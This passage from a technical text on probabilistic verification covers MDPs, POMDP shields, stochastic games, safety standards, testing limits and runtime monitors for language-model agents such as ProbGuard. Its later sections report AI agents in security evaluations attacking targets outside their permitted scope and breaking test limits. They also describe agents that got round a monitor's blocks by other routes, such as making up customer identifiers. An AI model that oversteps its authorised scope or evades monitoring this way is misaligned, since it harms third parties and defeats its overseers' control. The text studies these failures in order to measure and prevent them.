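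A Bayesian designer starts with a prior, a judgement of how plausible each possible collision rate is before the trials, and updates it as results come in. The designer then chooses the policy that maximises the average probability of success over the rates that remain plausible. This policy can differ from the one chosen for the worst case. Suppose the robot has tried the long route only 100 times, without a collision, and the short route 1,000 times, with 20 collisions. The chances of reaching the goal are again fixed, at 0.5 and 0.9 per attempt.

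| | Long route | Short route |
|---|---|---|
| Trials and collisions | 100 trials, none | 1,000 trials, 20 |
| Success in the worst case of a 95% interval | 0.932 | 0.967 |
| Average success, with all rates equally plausible beforehand | 0.981 | 0.977 |

The worst-case designer picks the short route because its risk is better known, while the Bayesian picks the long one. The Bayesian answer depends on the prior, especially when there is little data. The prior in the table has the same effect as two extra attempts, one of which ended in a collision. A prior equivalent to four extra attempts, two of which ended in collisions, would lower the long route's average to 0.964, and the Bayesian would then pick the short route.

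Averages also account for what the robot may learn on the way. In a Bayes-adaptive MDP, each state includes the robot's current belief about the transition probabilities, so a good policy may try the long route early because the result will improve later choices. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) combines such a model with a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton for an LTL task. There are too many possible beliefs to list, so at each step the agent simulates possible futures, drawing the transition probabilities for each simulation from its current belief. For a small grid, updating the belief only requires counting how often each transition has occurred.

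Hau and Abate compared this agent with a learner that builds no model. On a slippery 10 × 10 grid, one task was to visit two places in order while avoiding a third. The Bayesian agent completed it in 99.4 per cent of tests after 75 training episodes, and the model-free learner in 96.8 per cent after 125. The Bayesian agent needed fewer episodes on five of the six tasks and the same number on the other. This is reasonable evidence that it learns faster, but the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of Bayesian beliefs from that of having any model. Tracking the automaton during planning certainly mattered, because a planner that did so completed a three-stage errand in 99.8 per cent of tests, compared with 8 per cent for one that didn't.

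A cautious version rejects the planned action if the learned model gives it too high a chance of leading straight to an unsafe square. Over 40 training episodes it averaged 18.7 violations, compared with 21.5 without the check. Both figures varied by about 2.6, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

Which approach is better depends on the purpose. If a company runs thousands of robots in different buildings and its prior matches the variation among them, the average predicts how many deliveries will succeed. A regulator who must approve one particular building learns less from that average, because the robot there may have an unusually high collision rate.

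### Beliefs about a hidden state

So far the robot has always known whether it was at the start or at the goal. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent doesn't see the state but receives observations whose probabilities depend on it. The agent can combine them into a belief, which assigns a probability to each state. Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2020), in *Barrier Functions for Multiagent-POMDPs with DTL Specifications*, give the standard rule for updating a belief b after action a and observation z:

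b′(s′) is proportional to O(s′, a, z) × Σ P(s, a, s′) b(s)

The sum over all states s is the probability that the action has taken the agent to s′, before the observation is taken into account. O(s′, a, z) is the probability of the observation z if the new state is s′, so multiplying by it gives more weight to states that fit the observation. The results are then scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the robot has made one attempt on the long route, and its sensor beeps with probability 0.9 at the goal and 0.1 anywhere else. Before it listens, its belief that it is at the goal is 0.5. After a beep, the weights are 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the goal and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for everywhere else, so the belief rises to 0.9. A second beep raises it to 0.988, assuming the sensor's errors are independent. If a metal door near the start sets the sensor off every time, the second beep adds no information, and a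 belief of 0.988 is much too high.

LTL can require the robot to release its parcel only at the goal, but a robot that can't see its state has no way to follow this rule exactly. The designer has to specify how sure is sure enough. Distribution temporal logic (DTL), from the *Technical Report* (2013) that introduced it, allows formulas to refer to beliefs as well as hidden states. For example,

G(release → b(g) ≥ 0.95)

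permits the robot to release the parcel only when its belief that it is at the goal is at least 0.95. A formula can also mix the two, as in ¬c U (b(g) ≥ 0.95), which requires the robot to become confident that it has arrived before any collision happens. The robot can always check the part about its own belief, but it may not be able to check whether it has collided.

A robot that acts when its belief is 0.95 will still be wrong one time in twenty if its model is accurate, and its error rate could be anything if the sensor model is wrong. A formula that refers only to beliefs therefore doesn't replace a bound on the probability of delivering the parcel to the wrong place.

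Ahmadi and colleagues use such formulas in a safety shield, a program that overrides the robot's usual policy as little as possible. Suppose the belief in danger must stay at or below 0.05. The margin is 0.05 minus the current belief. The shield permits only actions that reduce this margin by at most a set fraction, such as one half, so a margin of 0.04 may fall to 0.02 and then to 0.01, but never below zero. Because the shield checks only one step ahead, it can run while the robot moves, but the check doesn't by itself show that a permitted action will exist at the next step. For rules that mention the hidden state directly, such as "the robot is not in the danger zone", the shield requires a belief of 1, which noisy sensors rarely provide.

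### What no algorithm can decide

Beliefs turn a POMDP into an MDP with infinitely many states, because a belief can take any value between 0 and 1. For most questions about long-run behaviour, no algorithm works on every POMDP:

| Is there a policy that … | Decidable? |
|---|---|
| reaches the goal with probability 1? | yes |
| visits the goal infinitely often with probability 1? | yes |
| visits the goal infinitely often with positive probability? | no |
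| eventually stays at the goal forever with probability 1? | no |
| reaches the goal with probability at least p? | no |

Baier and colleagues proved the second, third and fourth results in their work on probabilistic Büchi automata. In the two decidable cases, a program only has to track the set of states that are possible given the observations so far, and a POMDP with n states has at most 2ⁿ such sets. In the other cases, the exact probabilities can matter. As with Rabin's automata, accepting an approximate answer doesn't make the problem decidable. Even if the best probability of reaching the goal is known to be either above 0.99 or below 0.01, no algorithm can always tell which.

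These results are about POMDPs as a whole, and methods can still work on many practical ones. A deadline makes the problem decidable, since only finitely many histories matter. The problem is also easier if the hidden fact never changes. Suilen and colleagues describe multi-environment MDPs, in which the agent sees its state but doesn't know which of several fixed sets of transition probabilities applies. For these models, an algorithm can decide whether the agent can eventually stay at the goal forever with probability 1, using memory polynomial in the size of the model. A robot that doesn't know which building it is in therefore has an easier problem than one that can't see whether people are moving around it.

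Hidden states and uncertain probabilities can also occur together. *Solving Robust POMDPs with Omega-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2026) treats that combination as a game in which the agent has incomplete information.

### Opponents

Suppose an attacker can cause a collision at any time, for example by pushing a trolley into the robot's path. On the long route the robot's chance of success falls from 0.998 to 0, because the attacker can act on the first attempt. The 1,000 trials don't measure this risk if nobody attacked the robot during them. The interval MDP doesn't cover it either, because its collision rate can't exceed 0.0068.

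A stochastic game is an MDP in which an opponent also makes choices. In some states the agent picks the action, in others the opponent does, and chance then determines the next state. The value of the game is the highest probability of satisfying the formula that the agent can guarantee, whatever the opponent does:

max over the agent's policies of min over the opponent's strategies of P(φ)

The result can depend heavily on what the opponent sees. If he can block one of two corridors after seeing which one the robot has picked, he can always stop it. If he has to choose first and in secret, the robot can choose a corridor by tossing a coin and get through half the time.

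Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games*, give an example in which a robot must eventually stay at a charger forever (F G charging). If the robot goes down from the entrance, it eventually reaches the charger, but the opponent can then push it away. If it goes up, it also reaches the charger, where it jams with probability 0.1. Against the worst opponent, going down succeeds with probability 0 and going up with probability 0.1, because only the jam keeps the robot in place. If the opponent leaves the robot alone, both actions succeed.

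### Learning against an opponent

Bozkurt and colleagues also show how a robot can learn such policies without knowing the transition probabilities. They translate the LTL task into a deterministic parity automaton, which assigns a number to each move. A run is accepting if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is odd. The robot receives rewards for odd numbers, and the discounts are steeper for larger numbers, so the largest recurring number dominates the total. As in learning without an opponent, the policy with the highest total is guaranteed to be the best for the formula only if the discount factors are close enough to 1, and how close they must be depends on the unknown probabilities.

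A standard algorithm, minimax-Q, then learns a score for every action in every state. It updates each score using the highest score at the next state if the robot moves next, and the lowest if the opponent does. The algorithm plays both sides during training because the robot would learn little from a weak opponent. In grid experiments, the opponent saw the robot's action and could push it off course with probability 0.2. The robot had to either patrol a workspace or reach a charger and stay there, and in both tasks it had to avoid a danger zone.

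After training, the researchers used PRISM to calculate the lowest success probability that any opponent could force on the learned policy, which is a much stronger test than playing against a few sample opponents. On one grid, an earlier method hadn't found a good policy after a billion steps, because its chance of giving a reward was only about one in 100 million. The best new method learned all three grid tasks. A faster approximation makes the robot commit to one odd number. It failed on the hardest grid because, whichever number the robot chose, the opponent could respond by making another one matter. The automaton that guessed about the door failed for the same reason.

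The policy is robust only against moves that the game includes. If the designer didn't think to include trolleys, for example, the policy may not handle them.

### When the worst case is too cautious

In his dissertation, *Toward Assured Autonomy with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt (2024) concedes that controllers designed for the worst case "might be conservative", but argues that safety and security often justify this. The argument is convincing when somebody can respond to what the robot does, but weaker when the designer uses an opponent to represent what they don't know.

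If the opponent can cause a collision at will on both routes, every policy has a guaranteed success probability of 0, so the long route scores no better than the short one. The designer would still want the robot to take the long route, since most deliveries will meet no attacker.

The worst case can also combine errors that are unlikely to occur together. Suppose a delivery crosses ten corridors, each with the long route's odds, and the robot collided once in 1,000 trials in each corridor. With a separate interval for every corridor and an overall confidence of 95 per cent, the worst-case success probability for the whole delivery is 0.85. This assumes that all ten collision rates are at the top of their intervals, which would mean the robot was lucky in every set of trials. Taken together, the trials had ten collisions in 10,000 attempts, so the sum of the ten rates is at most about 0.018,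 with slightly better than 95 per cent confidence. The same data therefore give a success probability of at least 0.964.

Intervals also ignore links between probabilities. In the learning example, the correct button in one lift is the wrong button in the other. A robot that doesn't know which of the two lifts it is in can toss a coin to choose a button and keep pressing it, which succeeds with probability 1/2 in either lift. An interval MDP gives each button its own range of probabilities, so in the worst case both buttons lead to the basement and the guaranteed probability of success is 0. A model with two candidate environments avoids this, but it is harder to solve because the best policy may need memory and randomness.

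A designer who faces a real attacker can limit what the model allows him to do. Bozkurt studies attackers who interfere with a robot's movements but have to avoid detection, which rules out many of the most damaging moves. The limit can also be part of the formula. Suppose the attacker can block the robot's attempts but can't make it collide. He can still stop every delivery by blocking the corridor forever, so the guaranteed probability of ¬c U g is 0. For the formula

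G F ¬blocked → (¬c U g)

it is 0.998 again, because the robot has to succeed only if the corridor is free infinitely often. The designer would need a reason to believe that it will be, such as staff who clear the corridor every hour.

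## Probabilistic requirements for deployed agents

A formula such as P≥0.99(¬c U g) limits how often a system may fail. Regulators of industrial plants and aircraft have set similar limits for decades. Their rules show that a number such as 0.99 means little until the designer specifies what it measures, and that proving a system meets a strict limit can be very hard.

### Standards that set failure rates

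IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe. Its second edition (2010) defines four safety integrity levels. For a safety function needed at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown, the level limits the probability that the function fails when needed. For a function used more often or continuously, the level limits dangerous failures per hour.

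| Level | Needed at most once a year: failures per demand | Needed more often: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The columns roughly agree for a function that the plant needs once a year. A year has about 10⁴ hours, so one failure in 10⁴ demands is about one failure in 10⁸ hours.

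For large airliners, section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness regulations, as amended in 2024, requires that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single fault. Official guidance puts "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion per flight hour. According to European guidance, airliners used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of those. Regulators wanted new designs to have no more than one such system-caused accident per ten million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft could fail catastrophically in about 100 ways and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each about one in a billion per flight hour.

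The limit therefore applies to each kind of failure separately. If 1,000 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, the expected number of accidents is 0.09 from one kind of failure at the limit, and nine if all 100 kinds are at the limit.

IEC 61508 requires engineers to calculate failure rates for random hardware faults, but it doesn't require them to measure one for software. It addresses programming errors by prescribing how engineers must specify, write and check the code. DO-178C, aviation's software standard, also grades the development process, without assigning the software a failure rate or requiring anyone to measure one.

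### What a threshold counts

The delivery robot succeeds with probability 0.998 per task on the long route. If the company repairs or replaces the robot after each collision, it can expect about two collisions per 1,000 deliveries. This rate looks quite different in the other units shown in the table, which assumes that each attempt takes three minutes and that 100 robots each make 50 deliveries per day.

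| Expected collisions per … | Long route | Short route |
|---|---|---|
| attempt | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| delivery | 0.002 | 0.022 |
| hour of continuous work | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| day, whole fleet | 10 | 109 |

A success rate of 0.998 would mean ten collisions a day, which would probably end the service. If the company could accept one collision a year across the fleet, each delivery would have to succeed with probability 0.9999995.

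The choice of unit also affects how a designer can meet the limit. A robot that stands idle for nine minutes out of ten has a tenth of the collisions per hour, but each delivery is as risky as before. Idling doesn't help meet a limit per delivery, but such a limit allows total harm to grow with the number of deliveries. A limit for the whole fleet becomes stricter for each robot as the company adds robots. PCTL can express a bound per task and CSL a bound per hour, but the choice between them depends on who bears the risk. A person who works in the corridor all day cares about collisions per hour, while a customer who orders one parcel cares about collisions per delivery.

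### Copies that fail together

The expected number of collisions doesn't depend on whether the robots fail independently, but the chance of many collisions on the same day does. Suppose 1,000 robots each make one delivery a day. If their failures are independent, they have about two collisions on a typical day and almost never more than ten. Now suppose all the robots run the same learned policy, which fails only in a certain kind of low winter sunlight. If this light fills every building on one day in 500, the fleet still averages two collisions a day, but it has 1,000 on that day and none on the other 499.

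Copies of one policy have the same weaknesses, because the same input leads to the same choice. A faulty update affects every robot at once, unless the company tries it on a few first. Copies are also poor checks on each other. If two independent systems each miss an obstacle once in 1,000 times, they both miss it once in a million times, whereas two copies of the same network given the same camera image both miss it once in 1,000 times.

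Separate development protects against shared failures less than one might hope. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 programmers write the same program separately and ran each version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than independence would predict. Learned policies that share training data could easily have the same problem.

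### How much testing a rare failure needs

If a robot's failure rate is p, the chance that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The largest p for which that chance is at least 5 per cent is about 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. So 1,500 deliveries without a collision show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the collision rate is at most 0.002 per delivery.

To show that a system's failure rate is at most one in a billion per hour, a tester needs about three billion hours without a failure. One machine running day and night would take 342,000 years, and 10,000 machines would take 34 years. The system's true failure rate must also be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. If the true rate is half the limit, the system passes with probability 0.22.

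In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) made the classic argument that confirming the very low failure rates required of such software would take an infeasible amount of testing. They also rejected two proposed solutions. Statistical models that extrapolate from the faults found so far can't be validated at such low rates without the same amount of testing. Combining several versions of a program helps only if the versions fail independently, which testing can't feasibly establish either.

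Littlewood and Strigini argued in the same year that if a system has run for a certain time without failure, and we know nothing else about it, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. A stronger claim needs evidence from a source other than the test.

All these figures are valid only if the trials resemble real use and the system doesn't change. After a policy is retrained, earlier trials no longer count, because the new policy may fail where the old one didn't.

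The usual reply is that testing needn't supply all the evidence. Suppose the robot hits a person only if its planner heads for the person and a separate laser scanner then fails to stop it. If the planner does this on at most one attempt in 1,000 and the scanner fails at most once in 10,000 times, the combined rate is at most one in ten million. Testing the parts takes about 3,000 and 30,000 failure-free trials, compared with 30 million for the whole robot. (The confidence that both bounds hold is then at least 90 per cent, not 95.)

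The calculation multiplies the two failure rates, which is valid only if the parts fail independently. If steam from a kitchen blinds both the planner's camera and the scanner on one attempt in 100,000, the true rate is about 100 times the calculated one. Engineers have to argue from the design that no such common cause exists. They present this reasoning in a safety case, which the UK's AI Security Institute defines as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular context. A safety case can combine tests, calculations and facts about the design, but its conclusion is no more certain than the assumption of independence.

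### Checking a trained policy

A model checker can supply some of this evidence for a learned policy. If a neural network chooses the robot's actions and the designer has an MDP of the building, a program can run the network on every state the robot can reach and keep only the actions the network chooses. The result is a Markov chain, from which the program computes the probability that the robot satisfies the task. Bozkurt and colleagues checked their learned policies with PRISM in a similar way, leaving the opponent free to choose its own actions.

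The result covers every run of the model, and a one-in-a-billion event is as easy to include as a common one. The programmer doesn't have to understand how the network works. But if the collision rate in the model came from 1,000 trials, the calculation can't be more reliable than those trials.

An agent built on a language model is harder to check because nobody has an MDP of everything it may read or do. Researchers have built Markov chains for such models from the model's own probabilities and from recordings of an agent at work.

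### Chains built from a language model's probabilities

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. This process is a Markov chain in which each state is the text so far and each new token leads to a longer text. The Markov assumption holds exactly because the state contains the whole text.

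The difficulty is size. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, a sentence has 900 million possible continuations of just two tokens. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, reduce the chain in three ways:

- They stop after a fixed number of tokens, from 2 to 10 in their experiments.
- At each step they take the most likely tokens in order, until these have a total probability of at least α, such as 0.8.
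- They never take more than k tokens at a step, such as 15.

All the remaining tokens lead to a single kind of end state, which doesn't record what the text would have been. A scoring function gives each text a number, which for gender bias is positive if the text leans towards men and negative if it leans towards women. A model checker can then compute the probability of F(gender > 0), which means that the text leans towards men at some point.

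When Mistral-7B continued the text "The player won because", the continuation leaned towards men within five tokens with probability 0.0365 and towards women with probability 0.0030. The Markov chain had about 255,000 states, and building and checking it took over 13 hours. Given the first words of the novel *Lolita*, Gemma-7B produced five tokens very similar to the original with probability 0.33, and the smaller Gemma-2B did so with probability 0.06. Replacing "player" in the first prompt with "athlete" or "champ" led to much higher probabilities of a male-leaning text than replacing it with "contestant" or "jock".

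These numbers are lower bounds. When α is 0.8, each step may discard a fifth of the probability, or more if the limit of k tokens applies first. After five steps, two thirds of the probability may have gone to end states, and some of the discarded texts may lean towards men. For the same reason, a result of 0 doesn't mean that an outcome is impossible. Gemma-7B scored 0 for both men and women on the sentence about the player because, Gross and colleagues report, it didn't produce useful text from that opening. Discarding tokens can have little effect on the results for short texts. For two-token texts from Gemma-2B, raising k from 9 to 32,000 increased the number of states from 499 to 9,637 but changed the result only from 0.004 to 0.005.

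The method works for short texts from small models. The models tested have at most about seven billion parameters and are several generations old. Even with three candidate tokens at each step, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ possible texts of 100 tokens. An agent's work may involve many thousands of tokens. Much of what it reads also comes from websites and other programs, and the model's probabilities don't describe their replies.

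### Chains learned from an agent's behaviour

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a much cruder Markov chain from recordings of an agent at work and uses it to warn of problems before they happen.

The designer first chooses a few true-or-false statements that matter for safety. For a household robot that must not leave a stove unattended for too long, these could be "the stove is on", "the robot is in the kitchen" and "the time limit has passed". Each combination of truth values is one state, so three statements give at most eight states, however complicated the kitchen is. The designer also rules out impossible combinations and transitions.

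A program then counts how often each state follows each other state. In the stove example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of those cases, so the estimated probability is 31/184, or about 0.17. To avoid treating an unseen transition as impossible, the program adds 1 to the count of every permitted transition. If a state has three permitted successors and has occurred 30 times, a successor that has never followed it gets a probability of 1/33.

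While the agent works, the monitor finds the current state and looks up the probability that the agent never reaches an unsafe state from there. It raises an alert if this probability is below a threshold θ. For example, if θ is 0.9 and the agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on, a probability of 0.86 triggers an alert. The monitor can then stop the agent, or add a warning to its prompt and let it reconsider. For rules with a deadline, such as "move off within ten seconds of a green light", ProbGuard again uses the product construction, combining the chain with an automaton that counts down.

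Wang and colleagues tested the household version on simulated tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They learned each chain from 30 runs.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | 0.68 |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 0.60 |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 0.52 |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 0.26 |
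| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 0.25 |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 0.29 |

The warning cut unsafe runs by 65 per cent and kept 80 per cent of the completed tasks. Stopping at θ = 0.9 was far safer per run, with unsafe behaviour in only 2.6 per cent of runs, but the agent completed hardly any tasks. Per completed task (last column, calculated from the other two), strict stopping was only slightly safer than the warning.

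The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. Across seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law, ProbGuard raised an alert before every violation. Wang and colleagues report alerts up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but that figure comes from θ = 0.7, where every safe drive in their tests also triggered an alarm. At θ = 0.5, 75 per cent of safe drives triggered one. Only θ = 0.3 gave no false alarms, and at that setting the alerts came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead, with three of the seven under a second.

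A false alarm doesn't prove that the estimated probability was wrong. A drive with a 60 per cent chance of staying safe will usually end safely, but an alert at θ = 0.7 would still be correct about the risk. However, an alarm that sounds on every drive gives the driver no information.

Wang and colleagues also compared ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that sets its threshold on an STL robustness value. They point out that a single margin makes little sense for both speeds and distances, a problem that probabilities avoid. However, at the threshold where ProbGuard raised no false alarms, it warned earlier than REDriver's most cautious setting in two scenarios, later in three and at the same time in two. We would need REDriver's false-alarm rate to tell which monitor is better.

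### What ProbGuard's guarantee covers

ProbGuard has a PAC bound for the estimated probability of staying safe. For an error of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the household chains need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs and say that they did not aim to certify the models. Their results show that the monitor can be useful, but the PAC guarantee does not cover any of the tested chains.

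Driving is harder, because a car stays in the same abstract state for more than 99.9 per cent of control cycles. Tiny errors in estimating the rare transitions can cause large errors in the long-run probability, and the number of runs required becomes impractical. For driving, Wang and colleagues therefore use the raw counts, without adding 1 to each. This lowers the number of runs needed to between 185 and 1,016, but the guarantee then covers only the property the monitor checks, and transitions that never occurred in the runs count as impossible.

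An error of 0.1 is also large for the requirements in this section. If the true probability of safety is 0.998, the guarantee allows an estimate of 0.9. That may be accurate enough to decide when to warn an agent that fails 40 per cent of the time, but not to show that a robot has two collisions per 1,000 deliveries.

The bound doesn't cover errors from a poor choice of states. If the designer forgets to include whether the pot contains water, the chain treats a full pot and an empty one as the same state, and more data won't correct this. The recordings also come from the agent before deployment, without the monitor, so the chain may not describe how the agent behaves once the monitor starts adding warnings.

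### Writing the requirement correctly

Every method in this section needs a formal requirement, but people usually state requirements in ordinary language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for language-model agents, and concludes that translating ordinary language into formal requirements is the bottleneck. On one benchmark, 96.1 per cent of GPT-4o's translations were formally valid, but only 24.8 per cent had the right meaning. The best model trained for the task reached 34.2 per cent.

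The benchmark uses PDDL, a language for planning problems, rather than temporal logic. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do much better. For temporal logic, the studies in the review report that over 90 per cent of formulas are valid but that errors of meaning persist.

Such errors are dangerous because they are hard to notice. A translator might turn "reach the goal without colliding first" into ¬c ∧ F g. This is a valid LTL formula, but it forbids a collision only at the first step, so a robot that later hits somebody and drives on to the goal would pass model checking. Probability bounds can introduce further errors. As with the service that responds to requests, "at least a 98 per cent chance" may apply to each request or to the whole run, and the English sentence often doesn't specify which.

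Dantas and colleagues also graded the evidence for the field's nine main claims, using a scale from medicine. Two claims rated "moderate" and seven "very low", the bottom grade, mostly because each rests on one or two studies in a narrow setting. ProbGuard's early warnings are among the seven. (The review gives ProbGuard's completion rate with the warning as 80.4 per cent. That is the share of the unmonitored agent's completed tasks that it kept, and the actual rate is 47.7 per cent.)

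Of the 38 studies in the review, only ProbGuard uses a probabilistic model. A later check found ten eligible papers that the review had missed, and the review mentions another probabilistic monitor outside its sample. Even so, most of this work checks agents with yes-or-no rules, although the agents behave randomly.

### Two models that both break the rule

Results that AISI published on 28 September 2026 show why yes-or-no verdicts are not enough. In its simulated security exercises, AI agents had permission to attack some targets but not others. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra completed an attack outside the permitted scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

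Astra and Sol both violate "never attacks outside the permitted scope" and both satisfy "can stay within the scope", so, as with the robot's two routes, only their rates distinguish them. GPT-5.5's observed rate of zero doesn't prove that it never attacks outside the scope. The percentages for Astra and Sol are consistent with 14 and 3 runs out of 48, though other totals would also give them. If there were 48 runs, zero violations would be compatible with a true rate of up to 6 per cent, about the same as Sol's.

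AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, so the rates don't describe the product that customers use. The models may also have behaved differently because they noticed signs of a simulation. Each rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model. Rates also go out of date quickly. By December, AISI had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a different exercise, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

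The violation rate also depends on whether actions or runs are counted. Earlier in 2026, AISI stopped a set of evaluations after agents had acted outside the limits of the tests. It found such actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 per cent. Dividing the total number of actions, 19, by the number of runs would give 16 per cent, because an agent that broke the limits once often did so again. The rate also differed widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 broke the limits in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35.

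### Whether a threshold permits harm

A robot on a slippery floor has some probability of a collision whether or not anyone writes it down. Some people object to accepting any probability of failure because they think it gives the designer permission to harm a certain number of people. But no robot can meet a rule that requires zero probability of failure, and in practice people then either ignore the rule or leave the rare failures out of the model.

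But for an agent that optimises, the objection is literally correct. In the earlier trade-off between speed and collisions, the best policy under the limit of 0.01 had a collision probability of exactly 0.01, although always taking the long route would have kept it at 0.002. British safety law guards against this by requiring employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", even when they already meet a numerical limit. A designer can do something similar by keeping the limit and adding a penalty for each collision to the objective.

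An average can also hide who is harmed. Suppose one delivery in 100 passes a wheelchair user, and the robot's camera recognises wheelchairs so badly that all the robot's collisions are with wheelchair users. The success rate is still 0.998, but the robot hits one in five of the wheelchair users it passes. To prevent this, the designer has to apply the threshold to each group separately and test enough deliveries that pass members of each group.

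A slipping wheel also differs from an action the agent selects. The designer accepts some risk of slipping because nobody can eliminate it. An agent that opens a locked drawer without permission in 1 per cent of runs has the same kind of failure rate, but a program can check each attempt and block it.

### When to block an action

Where software controls an action, a hard rule is usually better than a threshold. For example, a rule that the parcel drawer never opens before somebody enters a code can hold on every run, because the drawer's controller ignores any earlier command to open it. The rule holds however often the agent tries to open the drawer, doesn't depend on any estimate of the agent's behaviour, and still holds after the agent is retrained.

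Blocking a forbidden action prevents harm only under three conditions. First, the controller must be able to recognise the action, which is easy for "open the drawer" and hard for "mislead the customer". Second, doing nothing must be safe, but a car that stops on a level crossing is in more danger than one that drives on, and a household agent that stops may leave the stove on. Third, the agent must not have another way to do the same harm.

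Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which the last condition failed. A monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of two customer-service agents' unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents tried others, such as making up customer identifiers. The result comes from one benchmark and two fairly small models, and nobody has replicated it.

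Agent-C, another system in the review, had better results by preventing the model from generating a command that breaks a rule, so that it has to produce a permitted one instead. GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and its task completion from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. These were retail and airline tasks with a fixed list of possible commands, where one would expect hard rules to work best.

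Dantas and colleagues suggest using both probabilistic monitoring for early warnings and hard blocks for severe violations that a program can identify with certainty. For the delivery robot, the drawer rule would be a hard block, and P≥0.99(¬c U g) would remain a threshold, since no controller can prevent every wheel slip. The drawer's lock can still break, but it is a simple mechanism whose failure rate engineers can measure, and standards like IEC 61508 were written to limit such failure rates.
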